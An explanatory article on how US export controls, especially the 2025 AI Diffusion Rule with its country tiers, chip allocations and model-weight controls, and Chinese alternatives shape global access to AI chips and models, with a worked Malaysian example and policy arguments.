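# Tiered access to AI and the rival American and Chinese technology blocs

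## Chips, models and export licences

The United States and China supply most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments now influence which other countries can have it. The US government mainly uses export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 it has applied them to the chips developers use to train and run AI models, first for sales to China and later for sales to about forty countries. The Chinese government has imposed its own export controls on raw materials that chipmakers need, while Chinese companies offer other countries an alternative supply of chips, cloud services and models.

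An access regime is a set of rules for who may obtain AI chips, computing power or models, and on what conditions. Some regimes sort countries into tiers and give every country in a tier the same terms. Others depend on a negotiated deal or on who the final user is. The larger question is whether these regimes are splitting the world into an American and a Chinese bloc, and what that would mean for the countries in between.

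### The AI stack

An AI service needs several layers of products, together known as the AI stack: chips, data centres and cloud services, software tools, models and applications. Chips have three rows in the table below because different companies, often in different countries, design them, manufacture them and build the manufacturing equipment.

| Layer | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
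| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei, Cambricon | |
| Chip fabrication and memory | Intel, Micron | SMIC, CXMT | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) |
| Chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Naura, AMEC | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | Many smaller national providers |
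| Software tools | CUDA (Nvidia), PyTorch (begun at Meta) | CANN (Huawei), PaddlePaddle (Baidu) | |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Mistral (France) |
| Applications | Microsoft, Google | ByteDance, Tencent | Local companies almost everywhere |

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California and has TSMC fabricate them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, whose lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Data-centre operators link thousands of chips together and either use them or rent them out. Programmers use the chips through software such as CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia hardware. Developers train models on these chips. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that are tuned during training. Leading American companies mostly keep their model files private and sell access over a network,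 while many Chinese developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

A government that wants to ration AI has good reason to start with the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy study, compares computing power with data, algorithms, talent and finished models, and finds it the easiest to govern. Big installations are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is easy to copy. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method, and failed. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, which they can hardly do with talent.

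Few companies make advanced chips. In 2020 TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and newer, and Samsung held the rest. ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip.

Those shares are several years old, and concentration is the advantage most likely to erode. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which a concentrated chip industry makes such control workable is already getting shorter. After a 7-nanometre chip appeared in Huawei's 2023 phones, some analysts concluded that the American controls were speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Others replied that the drive had begun long before the controls, and the dispute continues.

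### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US export licensing system. An exporter first looks up the item on BIS's Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of sensitive product a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Each entry lists the destinations for which the exporter needs a licence.

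The US sorts export destinations into country groups. Group D:1 holds countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. D:5, the most important group here, contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Groups A:5 and A:6 hold closer partners. A country can belong to both a D group and an A group, so the chip rules often cover the D countries "excluding" those also in A:5 or A:6.

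A licence requirement allows only the exports that officials approve, and they judge each application under a published review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. The choice of policy can matter as much as the requirement itself, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, when exported from the United States to China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence and had to meet new conditions, including testing by an independent American laboratory and a limit on shipments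 of each product to China of half what its seller ships to US customers. Even so, BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

Destination controls depend on where goods are sent, while end-use controls depend on who will use them and for what, wherever they are. The newest end-use control, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers advanced chips bound for a data centre in any country if the exporter knows that the data centre gives companies based in China, or another country in group D:5, more than a set amount of computing power. It can apply to chips installed years earlier if the data centre later takes on such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that exporters need extra licences to supply.

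Destination controls are easier to apply because a shipment has a delivery address. End-use controls follow the purpose more closely but depend on facts that may change after the sale. Ansari argues that chip controls in general require the ability to check how buyers use the goods, to spot diversion (passing goods to a forbidden buyer) through third countries, and to stop forbidden users from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. The controls do not themselves provide these abilities.

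American rules also reach goods made abroad, which gives them force in an industry centred on Taiwan. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, a legal briefing on the rules of December 2024, US jurisdiction covers all goods of US origin, everything shipped from the United States, and foreign products with at least 25% American content, or 10% for sanctioned destinations. The foreign direct product rules extend further, in what Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". Under these rules, a chip can need an American licence even if it contains no American parts and never enters the country, because its maker used American design software, technology or equipment.

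The foreign direct product rule for AI chips applies only when it covers both the product and either its destination or the company receiving it. But US export rules can also apply to China's own products. In May 2025 BIS published guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" those rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. BIS advised companies to confirm with the supplier that the chips had the necessary American authorisation.

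### Total processing performance

To control "advanced" chips, regulators need a number that separates them from ordinary ones. Theirs is total processing performance, or TPP. The full definition stands in the control-list entry that BIS reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

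MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of the work in AI. The formula includes the 2 because the industry usually counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

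NVIDIA lists the faster version of its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. TPP counts only "dense" calculation, which runs at half the speed, so the correct figure is about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit result is the same, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. At 64 bits, the chip performs only 67 trillion operations per second, which gives about 4,300, but the chip's TPP is the highest of these results.

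The strictest part of entry 3A090 covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, which is less than a third of the H100's score. It also covers those with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. A chip that scores exactly 1,600 is therefore covered if its silicon measures 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density test, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining a larger number of small, efficient chips.

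Analysts can also use TPP to add up different chips as H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing power. The limit in the data-centre rule of November 2026 is 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. But TPP does not measure memory, and AI chips often sit idle while they wait for data. The H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP, but its memory is larger and faster. BIS therefore limited both TPP, to 21,000, and memory speed, to 6,500 gigabytes per second, when it relaxed its policy for China in January 2026.

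### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created the chip entry and aimed it at China, citing military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. The entry covered chips that scored 4,800 or more on a forerunner of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS also added end-use controls on Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, extended the foreign direct product rules, and required Americans to obtain a licence before helping such factories even with wholly foreign goods. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* describes the controls as unusual because Washington acted alone, against one country, and on essentially commercial goods.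 The briefing also quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who had said shortly before that in such technologies the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Earlier policy had been to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

A year later BIS closed two gaps. Manufacturers could escape the 2022 definition by slowing the links between chips while leaving the processor as fast as before, as Nvidia did with its H800 for the Chinese market, so the new rule dropped the test of link speed and relied on TPP and performance density. Chinese buyers were also obtaining chips through third countries, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the licence requirement to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for members that are also in A:5 or A:6. Mondaq counts 43 countries, and the additions included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and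 Egypt. Licence applications for China still faced a presumption of denial, which now also applied to the rest of D:5, while those for the other listed countries got a presumption of approval. Exports to countries outside the list needed no licence under this control, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in D:5. A Chinese cloud company therefore now needed a licence to buy the chips for a data centre in Europe.

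The 2023 controls already divided countries into those that could buy chips freely, those that needed a licence and could expect to get one, and those that could expect to be refused. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the licence requirement to every country, but BIS never enforced it. In November 2026 BIS formally withdrew the rule in favour of narrower controls, including new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

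### What a technology bloc is

A technology bloc is a group of countries that rely on one leader's AI stack and accept that leader's conditions. A country whose companies run on smuggled Nvidia chips is not fully in the American bloc, because it has not accepted American conditions. Neither is a country whose government promises Washington to guard against diversion but runs its public services on Chinese cloud and Chinese models, because it does not rely on the American stack.

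The ties of a technology bloc run mainly between each member and the leading country, which can change the terms alone, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did for some forty countries in 2023. In a trade bloc such as the European Union, the members lower barriers to one another by mutual agreement. Military alliances rest on a promise of defence, and they need not match the ties of a technology bloc. The North Atlantic Treaty does not oblige a member to buy its chips from another member, and a country with no defence treaty may build its whole AI industry on American hardware. A shared technical standard also differs from a technology bloc, because it has no leader with that kind of control. American and Chinese companies both make Wi-Fi equipment, and no government can switch off a neighbour's Wi-Fi by withdrawing the standard.

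A country can belong partly to both blocs, because it can choose a different supplier for each layer of the technology stack. For example, a ministry might run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in a data centre owned by a local telephone company. The United States can attach conditions to the next shipment of chips. The Chinese developer has much less leverage, because it cannot recall a model that the ministry has already downloaded.

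## The three classes of country in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips from about forty countries to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, remains the most detailed attempt to ration AI by class of country. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Shortly before that date, BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

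The rule grew out of trouble with the 2023 controls, which required the United Arab Emirates and other countries to get licences for AI chips. Some licences came only after months of talks, in which the Emirati company G42 gave up its Chinese investments, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner. Winter-Levy (2025) explains in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* that US officials valued the result but found such deals too slow to repeat country by country, and wanted standard terms instead. They also wanted to keep the largest data centres in the United States while ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails", a phrase from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

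BIS first required a licence to export the chips in the strictest part of entry 3A090, or computers containing them, to any destination. It then created the tiers through exceptions and review policies that made the requirement easy to satisfy for some buyers and nearly impossible for others. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, stayed largely outside the system.

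### Who was in each tier

BIS listed 18 partners in the first tier, alongside the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS required that each partner's government have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and that local companies be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States.

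Buyers in these places could import any number of chips without a licence, but they had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies based outside the first tier, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. If a buyer received a total of 253 million TPP or more (about 16,000 H100s), the seller had to send the certificate to BIS.

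The first tier excluded many American allies, including 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and Turkey. (Winter-Levy puts the number at "almost two dozen", which is slightly high.) The rule also split the European Union, with ten members in the first tier and 17 below it.

The embargoed tier consisted of Country Group D:5 and Macau, which American export rules treat separately from mainland China. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the 22 members of the group. Besides China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, they are Afghanistan and Cambodia in Asia; Iraq, Lebanon and Syria in the Middle East; Belarus in Europe; Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela in Latin America and the Caribbean; and, in Africa, Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo.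 BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports of data-centre chips to this tier.

Every other country belonged to the middle tier. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counts about 150 of them. Most had no plans for large AI data centres, and the limits would hardly have affected them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore among the economies with the most at stake.

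The middle tier grouped countries that had previously faced different export rules. India, Poland and Malaysia had been able to buy chips without a licence and now faced a cap. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had needed a licence since 2023, even for small orders, and the new rule loosened the restrictions on those orders.

A company's tier depended on both where it had its headquarters and where it put the chips. An Indian company building a data centre in Germany could not use the first-tier exception and had to apply for a licence, while a Chinese company doing the same faced a presumption of denial.

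### Small orders and the country allocation

A buyer in the middle tier had several routes to chips, each with its own limit, which BIS set in TPP. The White House restated most of these limits as numbers of "advanced GPUs" (graphics processors), and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the same figures in Nvidia H100s. Dividing the TPP limits by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 confirms these figures.

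| Route | Who shared the limit | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | One buyer, with its whole corporate group | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Each calendar year |
| Country allocation | All buyers in a country without validated status | 790 million | 50,000 | 2025 to 2027 in total |
| Country allocation after a government agreement | The same buyers | Up to 1,580 million | Up to 100,000 | 2025 to 2027 in total |
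| National validated end user | One company in one country | 633 million, rising to 5,064 million | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Total installed, by quarter |
| Universal validated end user | One company from the first tier | 7% of the company's own total in any one country | Varies | Continuous |

The small-order exception, which BIS called Low Processing Performance, was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. The buyer certified that it had not used up its annual limit of 26.9 million TPP, and the seller forwarded the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, the seller had to notify BIS beforehand. Because BIS counted purchases from all sellers together and attributed them to the ultimate parent company, a buyer could not get more by splitting an order among suppliers or subsidiaries. The chips had to come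 directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. Chips bought under the exception did not count towards the country's allocation.

For anything larger, a company without validated status needed a licence, which counted against the country's allocation. BIS would apply a presumption of approval until the chips licensed for a country totalled 790 million TPP, and then refuse further applications. All of the country's unvalidated buyers shared this total, so an early applicant could leave little for the rest. To stop companies from reserving capacity they might never use, BIS required a purchase order with each application and limited most of these licences to one year instead of the usual four. It also planned a public web page showing how much of each country's allocation had been used.

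The regulation allocated each country 50,000 chips in total through the end of 2027, although some secondary accounts describe this as 50,000 a year, or 150,000 over the period. Its binding text sets 790 million TPP "for the period from 2025 to 2027" and describes the figure as a cumulative installed base, with no new amount added each year. The confusion may come from a sentence in the rule's introduction that has BIS totalling the chips licensed "in a given calendar year", whereas the binding text has BIS adding them up "cumulatively beginning in 2025". The small-order limit was annual, which may have added to the confusion.

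Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the allocations, and a country got capacity back when chips broke, went missing or left the country. BIS set no figure for the years after 2027 and said it would review the allocations annually.

A government could as much as double its country's chip allocation by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The White House described these arrangements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. BIS reserved a place in the regulation to list the countries that had qualified, but the list was empty when the rule came out.

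### Validated end users

The highest limits went to validated end users, companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into a national and a universal version. Chips received under either version did not count towards the country allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company "ABC", whose licensed chips count towards its host country's allocation until it becomes a national validated end user and receives its own allocation.

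Any company based outside the embargoed tier could apply for national status, which covered a single country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025), a law firm, works through the case of a Mumbai company that wants data centres in Kenya and Israel, and finds that it would need a separate authorisation for each. The limit on what the company could have installed in a country rose every quarter:

| Quarter | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
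|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 million | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 million | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 million | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 million | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 million | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

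BIS derived these numbers from a forecast of the cluster needed to train the most advanced models. It aimed to keep each national validated end user about 12 months, or one generation, behind those models. Several companies could hold the status in the same country, each with its own limit, so the rule did not cap the total computing power a middle-tier country could host.

It is less clear whether a company could get national status on its own merits. Under one passage of the regulation, Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting it. Another passage makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility, and the company may lose its status if either government ends the arrangement. Hughes Hubbard & Reed take the stricter reading and extend it to first-tier companies that want to operate in the country. If they are right, the largest allocations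 depended on diplomacy, and a well-run company could be refused because the host government had not signed an arrangement with Washington.

Only companies from the first tier could apply for universal status, which in practice meant mainly the big American cloud companies. A single approval let a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed tier, provided it told BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days, as appropriate.

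BIS limited how the holder could distribute its computing power among countries, instead of setting a fixed number. The holder could put no more than 25% of its total outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. An American holder also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. BIS measured the shares in TPP and included computing power owned by the company's parents and subsidiaries.

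An American company with a million H100-equivalents, for example, had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, and the rest in the United States or other first-tier countries. Those 70,000 alone exceed the basic country allocation. A middle-tier country could therefore host a great deal of computing power, but American companies would own much of it and rent it to local customers.

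### The conditions of validated status

Applicants had to accept a long list of conditions, some of them about the data centre itself. It had to meet the security controls the US government expects of cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The core server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

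Other conditions were meant to stop the chips from leaving. The company had to keep a record of who held them in transit, take an inventory on arrival, and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. Twice a year it had to report how many chips it had and where. Applicants for national status also had to show they could verify that the chips were still in the authorised country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to a signal from a secure server nearby. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is close.

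BIS also required companies to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and to vet more closely those who had worked for businesses based there. National validated end users had to give BIS a list of their customers. No company could let its chips support censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

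The conditions with the widest effect dealt with China. An applicant had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in the embargoed tier, and that it had no ties to those countries' armed forces. It had to disclose joint ventures with their companies and any investment from them above a low threshold. It also had to follow American rules on investing in sensitive Chinese technology as if it were an American company. Hughes Hubbard & Reed argued that applicants would in effect be voluntarily submitting to US jurisdiction, and that BIS had designed the system to make them choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

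These terms resemble those of a technology bloc, but they applied to companies rather than countries. A validated data centre in Jakarta was not allowed to have Huawei chips, but a ministry in the same city could keep using Huawei's cloud.

Most of the conditions applied from the start, but companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet those on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting.

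### The control on unpublished model weights

The rule also controlled some AI models, which no earlier BIS rule had done. A new control-list entry, 4E091, covered the weights (the learned parameters) of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published them. According to Winter-Levy, no model met the threshold in January 2025.

BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for a model's ability, and the entry explains how to count it. In a simple network with N parameters, each piece of training data passes forward through the network, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes twice as many, or 4N. For D pieces of data the total is therefore:

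training operations = 6 × N × D

A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion pieces of text, would take 1.02 × 10^26 operations to train, so the control would just apply. Later training counted as well. If more than 10% of the operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data and, if the other model was unpublished, those spent on training it. Without this provision, a company could have trained a large model, used it to teach a smaller one, and counted only the smaller model's training.

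At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit calculation, a reasonable rate for a large training run, 1,700 H100s (the small-order limit) would need nearly five years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. That fits BIS's description of the small-order exception as well below what training the most advanced models requires. A single company holding a country's entire allocation of 50,000 would need about two months. The allocation alone was therefore no firm barrier to training a model at the threshold, although BIS expected the leading developers to have moved well past it by 2027, and could attach conditions to the licences. BIS restricted validated end users directly instead of relying on chip numbers. They needed permission to train a controlled model outside the first tier, or to rent out computing power for that purpose to a company from outside the first tier.

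BIS set a presumption of denial for transfers of the weights themselves to recipients based outside the first tier. It reasoned that a stolen file can be copied anywhere at once, so a single leak could be permanent. Companies from the first tier could hold controlled weights without a licence in any country outside the embargoed tier if the site met the security conditions. An American developer could therefore run its best model in its own data centre in Abu Dhabi, but could not give the weights to an Emirati company. Emirati customers could still use the model over a network, because BIS placed no new restriction on that kind of access. Controls on who may use a model came later.

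A new foreign direct product rule also extended US export law to model weights produced abroad on controlled chips, even if no American had worked on the model.

Published weights were exempt. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could also train a published model further without making it subject to the controls, as long as the extra training used no more than 25% of the original number of operations or 2.5 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher.

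BIS designed the threshold to rise as open-weight models improved. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the rule would no longer cover unpublished models trained with fewer. BIS reasoned that people would have little reason to steal a model when a better one was freely available. Foreign developers, including Chinese ones, could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

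### A worked example: 60,000 chips in Malaysia

Suppose that in early 2025 a company based in Malaysia plans a data centre there with 60,000 H100s, to be running by the end of the year. It has no such chips yet. The cluster would total about 948 million TPP.

The small-order exception is open to the company but covers only 1,700 chips a year, or 5,100 by the end of 2027.

An ordinary licence would not cover the whole cluster either, because the cluster is larger than Malaysia's entire allocation of 790 million TPP. BIS would turn down part of the order even if no other Malaysian buyer had applied. The full allocation plus three years of small orders comes to 55,100 chips, which is still too few and would take two years too long.

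If the Malaysian government signed an agreement with Washington and obtained the full increase, the country's allocation would rise to 1,580 million TPP. The cluster would then fit, leaving 632 million TPP, or the equivalent of 40,000 H100s, for all other buyers in the country. If those buyers had already taken more than that, the cluster would not fit. The company can apply early, but it depends on its government to sign the agreement.

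National validated end user status fits the company best. Its limit reaches about 60,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025 and 80,000 in the third, and other Malaysian buyers cannot use it up. The company would have to remove any advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment it depended on, vet its staff, open its customer list to BIS and pass the security assessment. On the stricter reading of the rule, it would also need the agreement between governments. It could not use the finished cluster to train a model above the 10^26 threshold without permission from BIS.

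The company cannot apply for universal status because its headquarters are in Malaysia, but it could rent from an American cloud provider that has this status. The provider would need at least 860,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for 60,000 H100s to make up no more than 7% of its total, and more if it already had chips in Malaysia. Only a handful of companies operate on that scale. The ban on training controlled models would also apply here.

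Finally, the company could split the project, with 30,000 chips in Malaysia and 30,000 in Thailand, and apply for a licence under each country's allocation. Both applications would start with a presumption of approval if enough of each allocation remained. This could suit a business that runs finished models for customers, but would suit a developer less well because training a single large model works best when all the chips are close together.

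The requirements for the company in Malaysia would have risen quickly with the number of chips. An order for 1,500 would have needed only a certificate and some notices to BIS, while one for 20,000 would have needed a licence and an early place in the queue. A cluster of 300,000 would have required validated status and a wait until 2027. The company could not have owned a cluster of 400,000 there by any of these routes.

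## The arguments over sorting partner countries, and the rule's withdrawal

Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary when the AI Diffusion Rule came out, said it would help "build a trusted technological ecosystem around the world", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Yet the rule put many American partners in its middle tier, which limited the chips they could buy. Its supporters reasoned that computing power decides which country leads in AI, and that when chips are sold widely, China gains the use of them through smuggling or rental. They concluded that the largest clusters were safest in a few trusted countries, and they expected other countries to accept American conditions because nobody else could sell them comparable chips. Critics disputed each of these claims. Four months after the rule came out, the Trump administration announced that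 it would drop the rule.

### Computing power and AI leadership

*Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, describes computing power as a key bottleneck for every major AI company, in developing models and in running them for customers. It adds that leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba had acknowledged that American chip controls affected their industry. In a submission supporting the rule, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that American dominance in AI was "contingent on America's continued compute advantage". *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, explains that the rule used this advantage to influence how AI spread abroad.

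*Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, by another RAND author, instead describes the competition as a marathon rather than a sprint to build the first human-level system, and argues that the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy will win. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told BIS that wide use of American models is itself a resource, because developers improve their products with data from users around the world.

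This objection is weaker than it looks, because the rule left people abroad free to use American models over a network. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, made this point in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the new rule. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant also on the podcast, agreed that adoption matters most but still defended the rule. He thought Thailand would gain more by spending $5 billion on getting its businesses to use AI than on a national data centre.

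The host, Jordan Schneider, saw two risks for countries that only rent computing power. Washington could later switch off their access, and they might miss what developers learn from running their own machines. The Chinese company DeepSeek had learned this way, since it grew out of an investment fund with 15 years' experience of operating servers.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Malaysia worried American officials and analysts most. CSIS projected that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leasing 628 megawatts of it. Renting chips abroad was largely legal for Chinese companies. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

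Smuggling is harder to measure. Goodrich described reports of a data centre whose owners installed Nvidia chips, let the company inspect them once, and then shipped everything out. Miller asked what share of the chips sold to middle-tier countries was smuggled, and Goodrich replied that only the suppliers could know. The evidence showed that smuggling happened but not how much, and the amount matters when the remedy is a limit on some 150 countries.

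Defenders gave two reasons for limiting even honest buyers. BIS could not watch every site, so, as CSIS explains, it tried to reduce the surplus of chips that might reach China. Heim argued on the podcast that controlling computing power works better for governments than controlling individual chips, which are easy to smuggle. An approved data-centre operator has a continuing relationship with BIS and can check who its customers are.

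In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to keep the security standards for data centres but abolish the quotas and the second tier. If a site is secure enough for 10,000 chips, it is hard to see why the risk of smuggling alone would justify refusing it 100,000. Defending the quotas therefore required a further argument about where the world's computing power should be.

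There is also a case for letting Chinese companies rent chips through the cloud. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left cloud access largely unregulated for strategic reasons. Renting lets the US government see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps them as customers of American clouds, and allows Washington to cut off their access later. Smuggled chips give the United States none of these advantages.

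Even sympathetic analysts doubted that BIS could run the system. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that endorsed the rule's security aims, urged officials to match any revision to their capacity to enforce it. It also warned that even a short pause in the controls could set off stockpiling and smuggling.

### Keeping large clusters in trusted countries

Goodrich compared data centres with chip factories. The American share of world chipmaking fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20% as Taiwan, South Korea and others paid companies to build there, and Washington was now spending billions to win some of it back. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with over a trillion dollars between them, could pay companies to build AI data centres in the same way. Heim added that it also matters who guards a data centre, because a thief who copies a model's weights does not need the chips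 that trained it.

On these grounds, the rule was meant to preserve the existing distribution of computing power. According to SemiAnalysis data cited by CSIS, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and the first tier as a whole had more than three-quarters. Those shares match the minimums BIS set for American cloud companies. The basic allocation for each middle-tier country, roughly 50,000 H100s, was also substantial for the time. Goodrich pointed out that the fastest American supercomputer for modelling nuclear weapons had fewer graphics processors, at 44,000.

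However, the allocation would have looked smaller every year. CSIS calculates that about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,200 of its later GB300s, would provide the same computing power. A country that used its full allocation in 2027 would have the same computing power as one that used it in 2025, while developers elsewhere would have moved on to much larger clusters. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* also warned that the limits could become obsolete.

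CSIS expected the rule to hurt India more than any country except Malaysia. India's richest businessman, Mukesh Ambani, had announced a three-gigawatt data-centre campus costing $20 billion to $30 billion. In Brazil, the company Scala was proposing a campus of 4.75 gigawatts. Much of the displaced business would probably have gone to Australia, which was in the first tier and had land, energy and experienced data-centre companies. The rule's defenders replied that most middle-tier countries had no plans for such campuses. CSIS objected that barring a country from competing for them is different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed.

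Patel doubted that companies could simply move the chips to first-tier countries, because Western data centres were already short of space. Some sales would have been lost.

### Allies in the second tier

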